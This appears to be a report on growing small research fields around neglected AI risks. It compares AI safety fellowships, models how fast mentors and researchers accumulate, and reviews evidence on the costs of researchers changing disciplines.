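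Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their work. In *About my Job*, a former MATS research manager describes helping fellows set goals, prepare questions for their mentors, improve drafts and apply for jobs. He met each fellow for half an hour a week and spent about another hour working on their behalf, so 12 fellows would take about 18 hours a week. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 advertisement for a part-time post in London, gives each manager 8 to 14 fellows.

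A small field can hire research managers from outside the field. One former manager, who had spent ten years in financial technology, found that he could often help without a deep technical understanding of a project. Fellows may tell a manager about problems that they would hide from a mentor whose endorsement they need. But he warned that a manager who offers much support and little criticism at the start can let a fellow run uninformative experiments.

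After the winter 2023–24 round, fellows estimated that research management had helped them accomplish 14% more on average (median 10%). These are guesses by people who had enjoyed the programme, and there was no comparison group. Mentors reported a median gain of four productive hours over the ten weeks. Supervising another fellow would take at least ten hours of meetings in that time, so research managers probably improve supervision more than they increase the number of fellows a field can supervise.

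Research management also becomes expensive as a programme grows. At MATS, experienced managers begin to lead teams of three or four other managers, according to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs fellowships in Massachusetts, planned to double its cohort in 2026 while quadrupling its staff, it said in *Research Manager, AI Safety* on Built In.

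Halfway through a MATS round, fellows submit a research plan. In the summer of 2025, MATS used these plans to choose ten teams to give talks at the final symposium, and all 98 fellows contributed to a poster session (MATS, 2025). MATS also uses the two assignments to help decide who continues. Reviewers assess them without knowing whose they are, and MATS combines the reviewers' judgements with mentors' endorsements (MATS, 2026).

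About three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Even if each stays for only six months, the extension adds an average of about 20 weeks per fellow to the original 12, so a fellowship that copies only the twelve-week programme leaves out more than 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS. According to MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026), recent extensions have had 70 to 80 fellows, who typically finish with at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference.

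Results from an earlier, four-month extension were more mixed. In its retrospective on the 36 fellows who took part in 2024, MATS reported that about 75% had published something, counting blog posts and code. It also reported that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but was inconsistent about whether this meant 57% of those who had published or of the whole cohort. Only 18 people answered the follow-up questions. Many said the extension was the only time they had produced work that others could assess, which may explain why MATS now funds a longer extension.

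### Fellowships on neglected risks and at AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk brings fellows into its own research team. In its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, each fellow works on their own project for eight weeks with an experienced mentor. *Summer Research Fellowship* gives career development as the main purpose, and an earlier version added that research contributions were "not the main goal". This is a sensible aim for eight weeks because fellows can find out whether they want to work on s-risks, and a centre with a handful of staff can see them at work before it considers hiring them.

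UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised a three-month cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town, with 12 places and $3,000 a month plus accommodation for each fellow. Stipends for the whole cohort would total $108,000, less than MATS pays six fellows. Fellows could work on the safety of many interacting AI systems, gradual disempowerment or the use of AI to help people cooperate, or propose their own topics.

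Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes how several organisations shared the work of running the fellowship. AI Safety South Africa handled operations, the Cooperative AI Foundation provided research direction and mentors, and the University of Cape Town offered an institutional base. A foundation with money and mentors can therefore start a fellowship by leaving operations, such as housing, to a partner. The organisers borrowed their method from the PIBBSS fellowship, whose staff helped them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, other donors also contributed, and the company Lambda supplied the computing.

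The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports people for much longer. It chose 14 doctoral students from 240 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The best candidates can receive up to $40,000 a year for living costs, according to its *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th*. These students already have a university and a supervisor, so the foundation needs far fewer mentors of its own.

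People can also study a neglected risk inside a general programme. Eleos's chief scientist offers projects on AI welfare through MATS, and Anthropic's MATS stream lists model welfare among its topics. Fellows at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, work under a supervisor on a project of their choice, according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. A fellow there could choose to study AI-enabled coups without waiting for a mentor to suggest it. Relying on general programmes takes almost no resources from a young field, but the fellow may be the only person there who works on the subject.

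Companies can pay more. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute, and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. The fellowship lasts four months, and fellows work on projects that fit Anthropic's research priorities. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) lists model welfare as one of the fields. A fellow there might have better mentors on the subject than most universities could provide, but would have trouble pursuing a question Anthropic considered unimportant.

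The next Anthropic fellows start in January 2027, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks. The tracks on reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance could include capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, so applicants who want to reduce a particular risk should consider the track and likely mentors as well as the company. OpenAI's researchers also mentor fellows through MATS, alongside mentors from nonprofits and other companies.

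| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute | Who sets the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, January 2027 | 12 weeks, with an extension for most | $1,600 a week, plus housing and food | up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month, depending on the track | varies by mentor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | fellow and mentor, within company priorities |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026 | 8 weeks | not found | not found | fellow, with a mentor's guidance |
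| Cooperative AI, Cape Town | 3 months | about $700 a week, plus accommodation | Lambda donated it | fellow, from listed topics or their own |

Anthropic's weekly stipend is 2.4 times that of MATS, although MATS's free housing in Berkeley makes up part of the difference. A new fellowship on s-risks or AI-enabled coups cannot win a competition on pay. It has a better chance of recruiting people who already care about its topic and would otherwise have to study something else.

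### What each design choice costs

Fellows who work in the same place learn a lot from one another. After the winter 2023–24 round at MATS, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others named their peers. Remote fellows reported smaller gains in professional contacts, although only five people had been fully remote. These benefits matter more in a small field, where a fellow may have nobody at home to discuss the subject with.

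But meeting in person excludes some suitable people. The Center for AI Safety paid $25,000 to scholars who wanted to turn their research towards AI, but required them to spend twelve weeks in San Francisco, according to UNC's *AI and Society Fellowship*. Someone with young children or a job to keep might have to refuse. Almost half of MATS's 2024 extension fellows worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. The Cape Town organisers reserved at least 30% of places for people from South Africa, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, so part of the cohort would not need to cross a border. If mentors live in different countries, a fellowship could bring everyone together for the first and last weeks and run remotely in between.

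Whether fellows should work on a mentor's project or their own depends partly on their experience. A mentor's project is quicker to start, and the mentor has a reason to see it finished. But the fellow gets less practice in choosing questions, a skill that a field with an unfinished research agenda badly needs. Fellows who choose their own project might spend three of their twelve weeks choosing, then settle on a question their mentor knows little about. Letting beginners choose from a shortlist of projects, with a trial week, is a good compromise. A lawyer with ten years' experience of emergency powers probably has better questions about coups than a machine-learning mentor could suggest, and should be free to pursue one.

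A fellow with a year can make a false start and still finish something. Three months is often too short for that, but it lets a programme try out more people. A field that can pay for 120 months of fellows' time could train 40 people for three months, or ten for a year, or it could take 24 for three months and then keep the eight most promising for six months more. MATS and Pivotal Research in London both use this last design. Pivotal's programme lasted nine weeks in early 2026, and 70% of those who applied for an extension in its latest round received funding for up to six months, according to Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. The drawback is that fellows may spend their last weeks applying for the extension, without knowing whether they will have an income the next month.

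Programmes also have to decide whether a fellow should finish with a paper or a job. A paper is visible and lasting, and hiring committees ask for one. MATS reports that over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to their careers at the end of its winter 2023–24 round. Anthropic aims for its fellows to produce public output, and says over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. A later version of its terms, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives that figure for only one earlier cohort.

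Aiming to publish a paper can also distort the research. Conference deadlines shaped the work of MATS's extension fellows in 2024, and a fellow with eight weeks left will prefer a question that reviewers recognise. This is a particular risk for research on AI welfare or s-risks, where the important questions may not fit any obvious conference. In policy research, a short memo that an official reads might do more good than a paper.

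A programme that aims to get fellows jobs has to spend time on applications, introductions and alternative plans. In 2024, 3 of the 18 extension fellows who answered MATS's follow-up had no work five months later, and MATS attributed such cases partly to a lack of backup plans. It proposed regular career coaching and earlier attention to fellows with visa problems or skill gaps. Coaching doesn't create jobs, so in a field with two vacancies a year, fellows need to produce work that employers elsewhere would also value, or a proposal good enough to win their own grant.

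### How quickly a field can produce mentors

In winter 2024–25, MATS had far more offers of mentorship than it could use, but in smaller subjects a shortage of mentors can limit a fellowship. When MATS approached seven researchers in governance and strategy in 2023, only one wanted to mentor. A neglected risk may have ten possible mentors in the world, and we can estimate how fast a fellowship would increase that number.

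Take an invented field in which 10 mentors each supervise 2 fellows a year. A quarter of the fellows stay in the field, and half of those who stay become mentors three years after their fellowship. The number of new mentors each year is then:

mentors × fellows per mentor × share who stay × share of those who become mentors = 10 × 2 × ¼ × ½ = 2.5

So 20 fellowships a year produce no mentors for the first three years, and eventually two or three a year. If 10% of mentors leave each year (again an invented figure), their number falls from 10 to about 8 in the first two years. The first former fellows then begin to mentor, and the field reaches about 20 mentors after ten years. If no mentors left, it would reach 40.

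The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 10% exit rate unless noted. The middle column gives the first group of new mentors.

| Change | First new mentors in a year | Mentors after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 20 |
| Former fellows mentor after two years instead of three | 2.5 | 27 |
| 5% of mentors leave each year instead of 10% | 2.5 | 28 |
| Five established researchers join as mentors at the start | 3.75 | 30 |
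| Each mentor takes three fellows instead of two | 3.75 | 34 |
| Three-quarters of those who stay become mentors, instead of half | 3.75 | 34 |
| Half of the fellows stay, instead of a quarter | 5 | 52 |

Keeping half of the fellows helps most, partly because it is the largest change in the table. Doubling the number of fellows per mentor would have the same effect in the formula, but it would also double the time that mentors spend on supervision. In the winter 2023–24 round, 95% of MATS's mentors said that another fellow would take time away from their own projects.

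Extra fellows may also get less attention. If taking a third fellow reduced the share who stayed from a quarter to a sixth, the programme would gain nothing, because three fellows at one in six produce as many researchers as two at one in four. There would also be no gain if the field had only five vacancies a year, because all ten of the extra people trained would leave.

To keep half of the fellows, the field would need ten new posts or grants a year at first, instead of five, and more as the number of mentors grew. An organiser who can fund either more places or longer support should usually choose longer support. The main exception is a field that has vacancies but cannot find suitable people to fill them.

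MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors. In summer 2023 it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor, according to its retrospective on that round. The number of fellows per mentor fell to 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. Some mentors share fellows, so the supervision each fellow receives may have changed less than the ratio suggests. MATS could find new mentors at AI companies and established institutes, but a field of ten people has to persuade researchers who currently work on something else to mentor.

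### Signs that a fellowship is failing

The easiest sign to notice is a large number of unfinished projects. About a quarter of the fellows in MATS's 2024 extension had published nothing, not even a blog post. Some may have been right to stop, since an idea can turn out to be wrong or too dangerous to publish, so organisers should record why each project ended. If several fellows ran out of time, the projects were too large or started too late. If fellows waited weeks for comments, their mentors had too many fellows to supervise.

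Unfinished work is less of a loss when someone else can continue it. In one case at MATS, new fellows began extending a former fellow's research without knowing that person or the work. A small programme can avoid this by asking everyone to leave a two-page account of what they tried, with their code or sources, and giving these accounts to the next cohort on the first day.

Another sign is that mentors do not come back. In the invented field, losing two of ten mentors would remove four of the 20 places. Mentors may decline because they have changed jobs or want a year for their own research, but they may also have gained less than they expected. After the winter 2023–24 round, far fewer MATS mentors said the programme had advanced their research than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors expecting too much of ten weeks. Organisers can ask mentors before each round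 what they hope to gain, and afterwards whether they would take the same fellow on the same terms.

Fellows' topics can also drift towards their mentors' existing work. More than half of the final presentations in MATS's winter 2023–24 round featured interpretability, and MATS decided that the subject was overrepresented. This can happen without anyone planning it. If most available mentors work on interpretability, they will propose interpretability projects, and the fellows they train will later propose more.

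Drift is harder to recognise when a field deliberately borrows methods from neighbouring fields. For its 2025 fellowship, the Center on Long-Term Risk advertised empirical AI safety research with an s-risk motivation. Such a project may be the best available way to study how a model becomes malicious, or it may be an ordinary safety project that mentions s-risks only in its introduction. Organisers can ask each fellow at the start which result would change someone's view of s-risks, and reconsider the project if no result would.

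Organisers can also compare the topics fellows came to study with the topics they presented. If nine fellows in a hypothetical cohort of 12 applied to work on AI welfare and only three presented work on it, the programme should find out when the other six changed topics. Some may have found a better question. If most switched in the week when mentors proposed projects, the programme needs different mentors or should let fellows bring their own questions.

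## Bringing in researchers from other disciplines

When only ten researchers work on a risk, new mentors emerge slowly, so organisers also need people who already have careers in other subjects. They might want a philosopher for AI welfare, a game theorist for conflict between AI systems or a political scientist for AI-enabled coups. Researchers who study science call a move away from one's earlier topics a pivot, and several studies have tried to measure its drawbacks.

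### How impact falls with distance

The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less influence their new work tends to have. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) called this the pivot penalty. They studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Academica's summary of a *Nature* editorial on the study.

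The team measured distance by the journals that a paper cites. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, an earlier version with a slightly different sample, explain the calculation. Let A be the number of times a new paper cites each journal, and B the same counts for its author's papers from the previous three years. Then:

size of pivot = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

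The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a philosopher took 80% of her past references from one philosophy journal and 20% from one neuroscience journal. If her first paper on AI welfare takes 40% from the philosophy journal, 20% from the neuroscience journal and 40% from a machine-learning journal, the pivot is 0.27. If the shares are instead 10%, 10% and 80%, the pivot is 0.85. Real papers cite many more journals, so even ordinary work scores quite high. The median in 2020, excluding COVID-19 research, was 0.60.

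Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. They applied the same test to patents, using technology codes instead of journals to measure distance.

| Share of hits | Closest to earlier work | Furthest from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Papers, comparing each researcher only with themselves | about 7.1% | about 3.2% |
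| Patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The second row, calculated from the differences they report, shows that about three-quarters of the gap remains between papers by the same person. The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 fields they studied and has grown over five decades. Large moves were even scarcer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers, so they didn't bring rare but exceptional successes either.

People may also move because their old research has stalled, which would make moving look worse than it is. To account for this, Hill and colleagues compared researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the 146,744 affected researchers made slightly larger pivots than the others, and their share of hits fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 16,413 who had cited the retracted paper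 repeatedly, the pivots were larger and the fall was 0.7 points. This is better evidence that moving lowers impact, but losing a result they had built on could also have harmed the researchers' work directly.

COVID-19 drew researchers from every field into a subject that none of them had studied before 2020. By May of that year, 4.5% of new papers were about the disease, and their median pivot was 0.82. These papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the past hit rates of the journals that published them. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals on average, but those from researchers who had moved furthest did much worse than those from researchers who were already close to the subject. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse on average than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots.

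Reputation explains part of the penalty. The penalty was about 28% less steep when the same researcher published work close to and far from their earlier research in one journal, where both reach similar readers. Missing expertise probably explains most of the rest. Papers far from their authors' earlier work combined ideas in unusual ways but seldom used the combinations that specialists already knew to be useful. A newcomer to AI welfare is likely to make the same mistake, for instance by proposing a test of self-awareness without knowing that language models can learn to pass it from their training data.

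### Does the penalty apply to a neglected risk?

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the study's data but said it explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The anonymous reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the results, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. Hill and colleagues had tried counting citations over different periods and measuring distance by field, and found similar results.

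Citations may undervalue work in a small field. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others from the same year and field, but they defined fields as broadly as whole disciplines. If only 30 people write about a subject, a paper that all of them cite may still fall short of the top 5% in philosophy. The team also found that patents cited distant papers less often and that distant patents added less to a company's market value. These patent measures don't help much with AI welfare or s-risks, where useful results might never lead to a patent.

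The measure is also of little use for studying people after they have moved. It compares a paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who has spent three years on AI-enabled coups no longer counts as pivoting when they write another paper on them. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose first attempt fails should give up or keep learning the new subject.

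Evidence from doctoral students suggests that training can make up for much of the disadvantage of changing subject. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public university. Students who had changed subject took longer to graduate, and the average pivot lowered the rate of graduation at any given time by 10.7%. But they published about as much early work as other students and received about as many citations. The university had already chosen the most promising of them, so people who change subject without such training might do worse.

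Keeping to the same topic can also be a disadvantage when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed scientists at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, through the rise of deep learning. Those who kept to their topics received fewer citations than others, and the popularity of different topics explained only about a fifth of the difference. Everyone in the comparison already published on machine learning, so the finding supports changing topics within a discipline more than moving between disciplines.

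In the comparison of each researcher's own work, the work closest to their earlier research produced hits about 2.2 times as often as the most distant. Even the largest move would therefore break even if a hit on the new subject were worth 2.2 times as much as one on the old. A neglected risk could well meet that condition, because so few people work on it. This estimate is rough, because a hit is a poor measure of useful research, but it suggests that the penalty should affect how researchers change subject more than whether they do.

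Hill and colleagues advise organisations to consider hiring experts in a new area instead of expecting their current staff to retrain. This isn't possible when a risk has only a dozen specialists. Organisers then have to recruit people from other fields, and should start with those who have the least to learn.

### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. For each of these competitions, Myers combined the amount available, typically $2–3 million, with how close the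 subject was to each scientist's earlier work and whether the scientist applied (Myers, 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

The reasoning is that scientists reveal the cost of moving by the competitions they ignore:

extra money needed = fall in the chance of applying because of distance ÷ rise in that chance per extra dollar

Suppose a more distant subject lowers the chance that a scientist applies by 2 percentage points, and an extra $1 million raises it by half a point (both figures are invented). The funder would then have to add $4 million to make the scientist as likely to apply as before. Myers's own model is more complicated, partly because scientists also consider how many others will compete.

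Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is a common amount of change in his data. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants, and four times the maximum grant in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call. In an earlier draft, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he considered a small difference, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

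These sums are a poor guide to the cost of recruiting a philosopher. A medical scientist often has a laboratory, specialised equipment and staff whose skills suit the old subject, and the money would pay for research as well as encourage a switch. A game theorist has much less to replace. Someone already worried about a risk may also accept less money to work on it, whereas the NIH's applicants had no particular reason to prefer the topics it chose.

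The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that researchers' similarity to a competition's subject affected whether they applied much more than the amount of money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An organiser with a list of 1,000 game theorists should therefore write personally to the ten whose papers are closest to the field's questions before offering larger grants to everyone.

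Myers also tested whether the grants changed scientists' work by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Many professors recruited to a field with a single grant will probably return to their old topics. Still, he found that scientists who applied for targeted grants appeared to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of such grants.

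### How to make the move easier

The evidence is strongest for small moves between fields that let researchers reuse a familiar method. Both the pivot study and Myers's work suggest that small moves are much easier than large ones, although neither examined separately whether researchers kept their method or their subject. A psychologist who tests how children understand other people's beliefs could try similar tests on language models. She would have to learn how models are trained, but would already know how to design an experiment and rule out other explanations. If she instead studied how to make computer chips report what they are used for, she would have to learn almost everything from the beginning.

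The evidence for working with co-authors who already know the field is weaker. COVID-19 papers averaged 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and their authors worked unusually often with new colleagues. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact, but the penalty for changing subject remained in every kind of team. Xiang and colleagues' results for doctoral applicants also suggest a benefit. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field reduced the disadvantage of changing subject by an estimated 74%, but the result was statistically significant with only two of their three measures of distance. In a small field, an organiser can at least make sure that a specialist reads each newcomer's first draft.

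Paying someone's **salary for a transition year** could plausibly help, but no study here tests it. Myers noticed that major scientific funders offer virtually no money for changing direction, because grants almost always pay for producing results. The pivot study suggests why such money might help, since newcomers mainly lack knowledge that takes time to acquire. For the same reason, a one-year grant pays for the period in which someone is probably least productive, and may end just as they become useful. A funder who expects to pay for only one year should choose people who have a job to return to or a good chance of finding one.

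**Teaching relief** is also untested as a way to change fields, but it could cost less than a full salary. In an example with invented figures, a professor spends half her time teaching four courses, 30% on research and the rest on administration. Paying her university $12,000 for each of two courses frees a quarter of her time for $24,000. If she also moves her existing research to the new subject, the subject gains 55% of a full-time researcher, at about $44,000 per full-time year. Paying her $110,000 annual salary instead would cost two and a half times as much for the same amount of time. The saving disappears if she uses the freed time to finish an old book.

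A part-time start lets someone find out, with little commitment, whether they like the work and are good at it. A lawyer might spend one day a week for six months on a paper about who could legally order an AI system to stop obeying a president. This fits the evidence in favour of short moves, but one day a week may be too little to learn a technical subject. A part-time start is probably better for people who bring knowledge the field lacks than for people who need to learn machine learning from the beginning.

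Newcomers can also reduce the penalty by choosing where to publish. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports that journals and reviewers do not penalise interdisciplinary work everywhere, and that the effects are modest and vary with the kind of interdisciplinarity. Journals that call themselves interdisciplinary rated such work more highly, whether its topic or its sources crossed disciplines. A philosopher's first paper on AI welfare may therefore do better in one of these journals than in a machine-learning journal whose reviewers expect experiments.

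### Which disciplines suit which risks

**AI welfare** draws mainly on philosophy and the science of consciousness. Philosophers such as Robert Long can work out what different theories of consciousness would imply for a language model, and which observations would distinguish them. Consciousness scientists have experience with people who cannot report what they feel. Marek Kowalski, a physician with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, studied how ketamine anaesthesia alters consciousness. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists him as a participant in its AI safety fellowship, where he wants to develop ways to detect self-awareness in models as a first step towards protecting their welfare.

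After his move, Kowalski is asking the same question about models instead of brains, which could cause problems. A signal that separates waking patients from anaesthetised ones depends on facts about brains, and a model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Someone in his position would be wise to work with an engineer who can say which of a model's internal states are comparable to a brain's, and a philosopher who can say what the comparison would prove.

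Game theorists have an easier route into cooperative AI because the field already uses their mathematics. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory studies games between advanced AI agents. For example, two copies of the same model may reason in the same way, so each can learn something about the other's choice from its own. This problem is new to game theorists, but it resembles problems they know. Other disciplines can also contribute. Allan Dafoe, who led the field's founding paper, trained as a political scientist.

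Recruiting political scientists to study concentration of power is so far more an intention than an established practice. In its 2026 call, Longview tried to interest scholars who already study related subjects, but only one of ERA's 26 winter fellows mentions concentration of power as an interest, and he is an undergraduate in computer science and public policy. A political scientist who studies coups could begin with cases she already knows, recording how often soldiers or officials stopped an attempt by refusing an order, what each had refused to do, and which of those tasks an AI system could perform. A machine-learning researcher could help with the last step.

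ERA's fellows also include people who have moved much further from their original fields. Kyungeun Lim worked on dark matter and neutrinos and co-authored more than 25 physics publications. She then worked in industry for several years, on machine learning and data science, before researching how to make models forget information and how they work internally. She now applies the methods of experimental physics to AI safety tests. Her industry jobs paid her while she learned technical skills that many physicists would need. Scott Blain, a cognitive scientist, made a smaller change, from studying human social reasoning to testing language models for deception and manipulation.

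A field should be careful about recruiting everyone from the most convenient discipline. If all its mentors are game theorists, they may treat conflict between AI systems as a problem of incentives and overlook a war that starts because one system misreads a signal. Bioethics had a similar problem when philosophers displaced many of the theologians who had worked on it first. Recruiting from two or three disciplines at the start makes meetings harder but is probably worth it.

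### PIBBSS and career-transition grants

The PIBBSS fellowship recruits researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and philosophy. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and an organisation called Principles of Intelligence now runs the fellowship. Each fellow spends about three months on an AI safety project with a mentor who already works in that field.

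This arrangement lets fellows keep using what they know while the mentor supplies what they lack. An ecologist who studies how one species comes to depend on another could use the same models to study how people come to depend on AI systems, a central question in gradual disempowerment. She would learn within three months whether the comparison was useful, and could return to her department if it was not. However, fellows may produce elegant analogies that no AI researcher can use. Mentors can reduce this risk by asking in the first week what a fellow's model predicts that a simpler account would not.

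The Cape Town fellowship's organisers borrowed their method from PIBBSS, which shows that others consider it practical. There appears to be no published comparison of PIBBSS fellows with similar researchers who did not take part, so it is unclear whether the method brings people into the field who would otherwise have stayed away.

Career-transition grants suit people who need more time, or whose subject has no fellowship. The funder pays a person, rather than a laboratory, to study a new subject, try a first project or look for a job. Longview's funding for individuals and the Center for AI Safety's awards to scholars are examples. A grant that doesn't require a stay in another city can support a lawyer in Nairobi or a professor who cannot leave her students, but they have to find their own colleagues.

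Applicants for these grants have no record in the new field, so a funder has to judge them by other evidence, such as what they achieved in their old subject, which of their skills will carry over, and who has agreed to comment on their work. A short piece of writing on the new subject is also worth requesting, because someone who hasn't managed to write four pages in their spare time may not enjoy writing about it for a year. The funder should also ask what the applicant will do if the move fails, and be willing to pay for a few extra weeks of job searching.

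Most of the evidence for such grants is stories from people who did well, such as Marius Hobbhahn. Funders could learn more from figures for all their recipients, including those who went back to their old subjects. Finding out after four months that someone dislikes research on s-risks costs less than finding out three years into their doctorate.

### Mid-career researchers and new graduates

New graduates who change subject risk relatively little, at least on entry. In the Michigan team's study, 38.5% of doctoral applicants were applying outside the subject of their previous degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A fall of 0.06 points in an applicant's average undergraduate grade would have had the same effect. Their slower graduation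 is a larger drawback, because an extra year as a student is a year without a proper salary.

The greater risk for graduates is specialising in a subject that may have no jobs. Someone who writes a thesis on AI-enabled coups in a political science department can still apply for political science posts, but a graduate who skips the doctorate for a series of short fellowships may have nothing to show an employer outside AI safety. However, graduates can spend four years learning both machine learning and the philosophy of mind, which few professors could do, and those who stay may work on the subject for decades.

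Mid-career researchers have more to lose. The pivot penalty was slightly larger later in people's careers, and papers that acknowledged a grant tended to stay close to their authors' earlier work. A biologist who needs grants to pay six staff could therefore lose the laboratory before the new research produces anything. Outside universities, a lawyer who leaves a firm for a year may lose clients and a chance of promotion. Many mid-career people also have children or a mortgage, so the stipend of a student fellowship is not enough.

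Unlike a new graduate, a professor from another discipline already has a salary, can supervise students and knows how to get a paper through review. If she gives a fifth of her time to AI welfare and one doctoral student works on it full time, the field gains 1.2 full-time equivalents without creating a senior post. Established researchers can also become mentors sooner than new graduates, and they have the standing that Frickel and Gross thought a new movement needed.

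Some mid-career people have valuable knowledge that never appears in citations. ERA's fellows include James Chai, who advised Malaysia's economy minister and led policies on AI infrastructure and semiconductors, and Jamie Johnson, who advises banks and other financial institutions on regulation. Johnson wants to find out what AI governance can learn from the rules for complex financial markets. A graduate who read the same rules would not know which ones banks had learned to get around.

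Graduates and professors therefore need different offers. A graduate mostly needs a supervisor, a recommendation from someone in the field and enough money to finish a qualification that other employers will accept. A professor is more likely to want teaching relief, a good postdoctoral researcher or a co-author who can explain how language models work. An application form with a coding test would probably put her off. An organiser who wants her help should read her papers first and suggest one question she is unusually well placed to answer.

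## Keeping people and institutions in the field

A professor who accepts such an invitation helps the field only for as long as she stays in it. Imagine a field that gains the same number of people every year and loses the same share of its members:

size next year = size this year + entrants − (exit rate × size this year)

The field stops growing when as many people leave as join, so it levels off at:

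final size = entrants per year ÷ exit rate

With ten entrants a year and an exit rate of 20%, that is 50 people. With an exit rate of 10%, it is 100. (All of these figures are invented.)

A lower exit rate takes years to make a large difference to headcount. A field that started from nothing and recruited ten people a year would have 34 people after five years if 20% left each year, and 41 if 10% did. After ten years, it would have 45 and 65 respectively. An organiser who judged by the first few years might conclude that retention hardly mattered and spend everything on recruitment.

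The effect on experience is larger. At its final size, the field with a 20% exit rate has about 16 people who joined at least five years ago, while the field with a 10% exit rate has about 59. These people are the most able to supervise newcomers, and they remember which ideas have already failed.

Keeping people longer doesn't enlarge a field if nobody will pay for more posts. If there is money for 50 people, halving the exit rate cuts vacancies from ten a year to five but leaves the field at 50. The number with at least five years' experience still rises, from 16 to about 30, but newcomers find it harder to get in. Some turnover is also healthy, since some people discover that they dislike the work or aren't good at it.

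### How many fellows stay

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. Around 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls this figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that it was so high, but Clay replied that MATS had found a similar share among its alumni.

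The true share still working in AI safety is probably lower. Clay's data include people who were still in their fellowships and had not had time to leave the field. Someone who has left also has less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. If 150 of the 647 were current fellows (an invented figure) and all of them counted as working in AI safety, the share among the other 497 would be 74%.

A retention figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. If the average person in the dataset finished a year ago, Clay's 80% implies that 20% leave each year. If the average is two years, it implies that about 11% do. With ten entrants a year, the field would level off at 50 people in the first case and about 95 in the second. Clay suggests finding out who remains after one, two and three years, which would resolve the ambiguity.

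For a neglected risk, 80% is an upper limit on retention, because it includes fellows who have moved to other areas of AI safety. For example, it counts a fellow who studied AI welfare and now works on interpretability, even though AI welfare has lost a researcher.

Clay was more careful about how many people took more than one fellowship. The table shows the overall result and the results for four of the nine programmes. The last of them, Talos Network, focuses on placing people in jobs.

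| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
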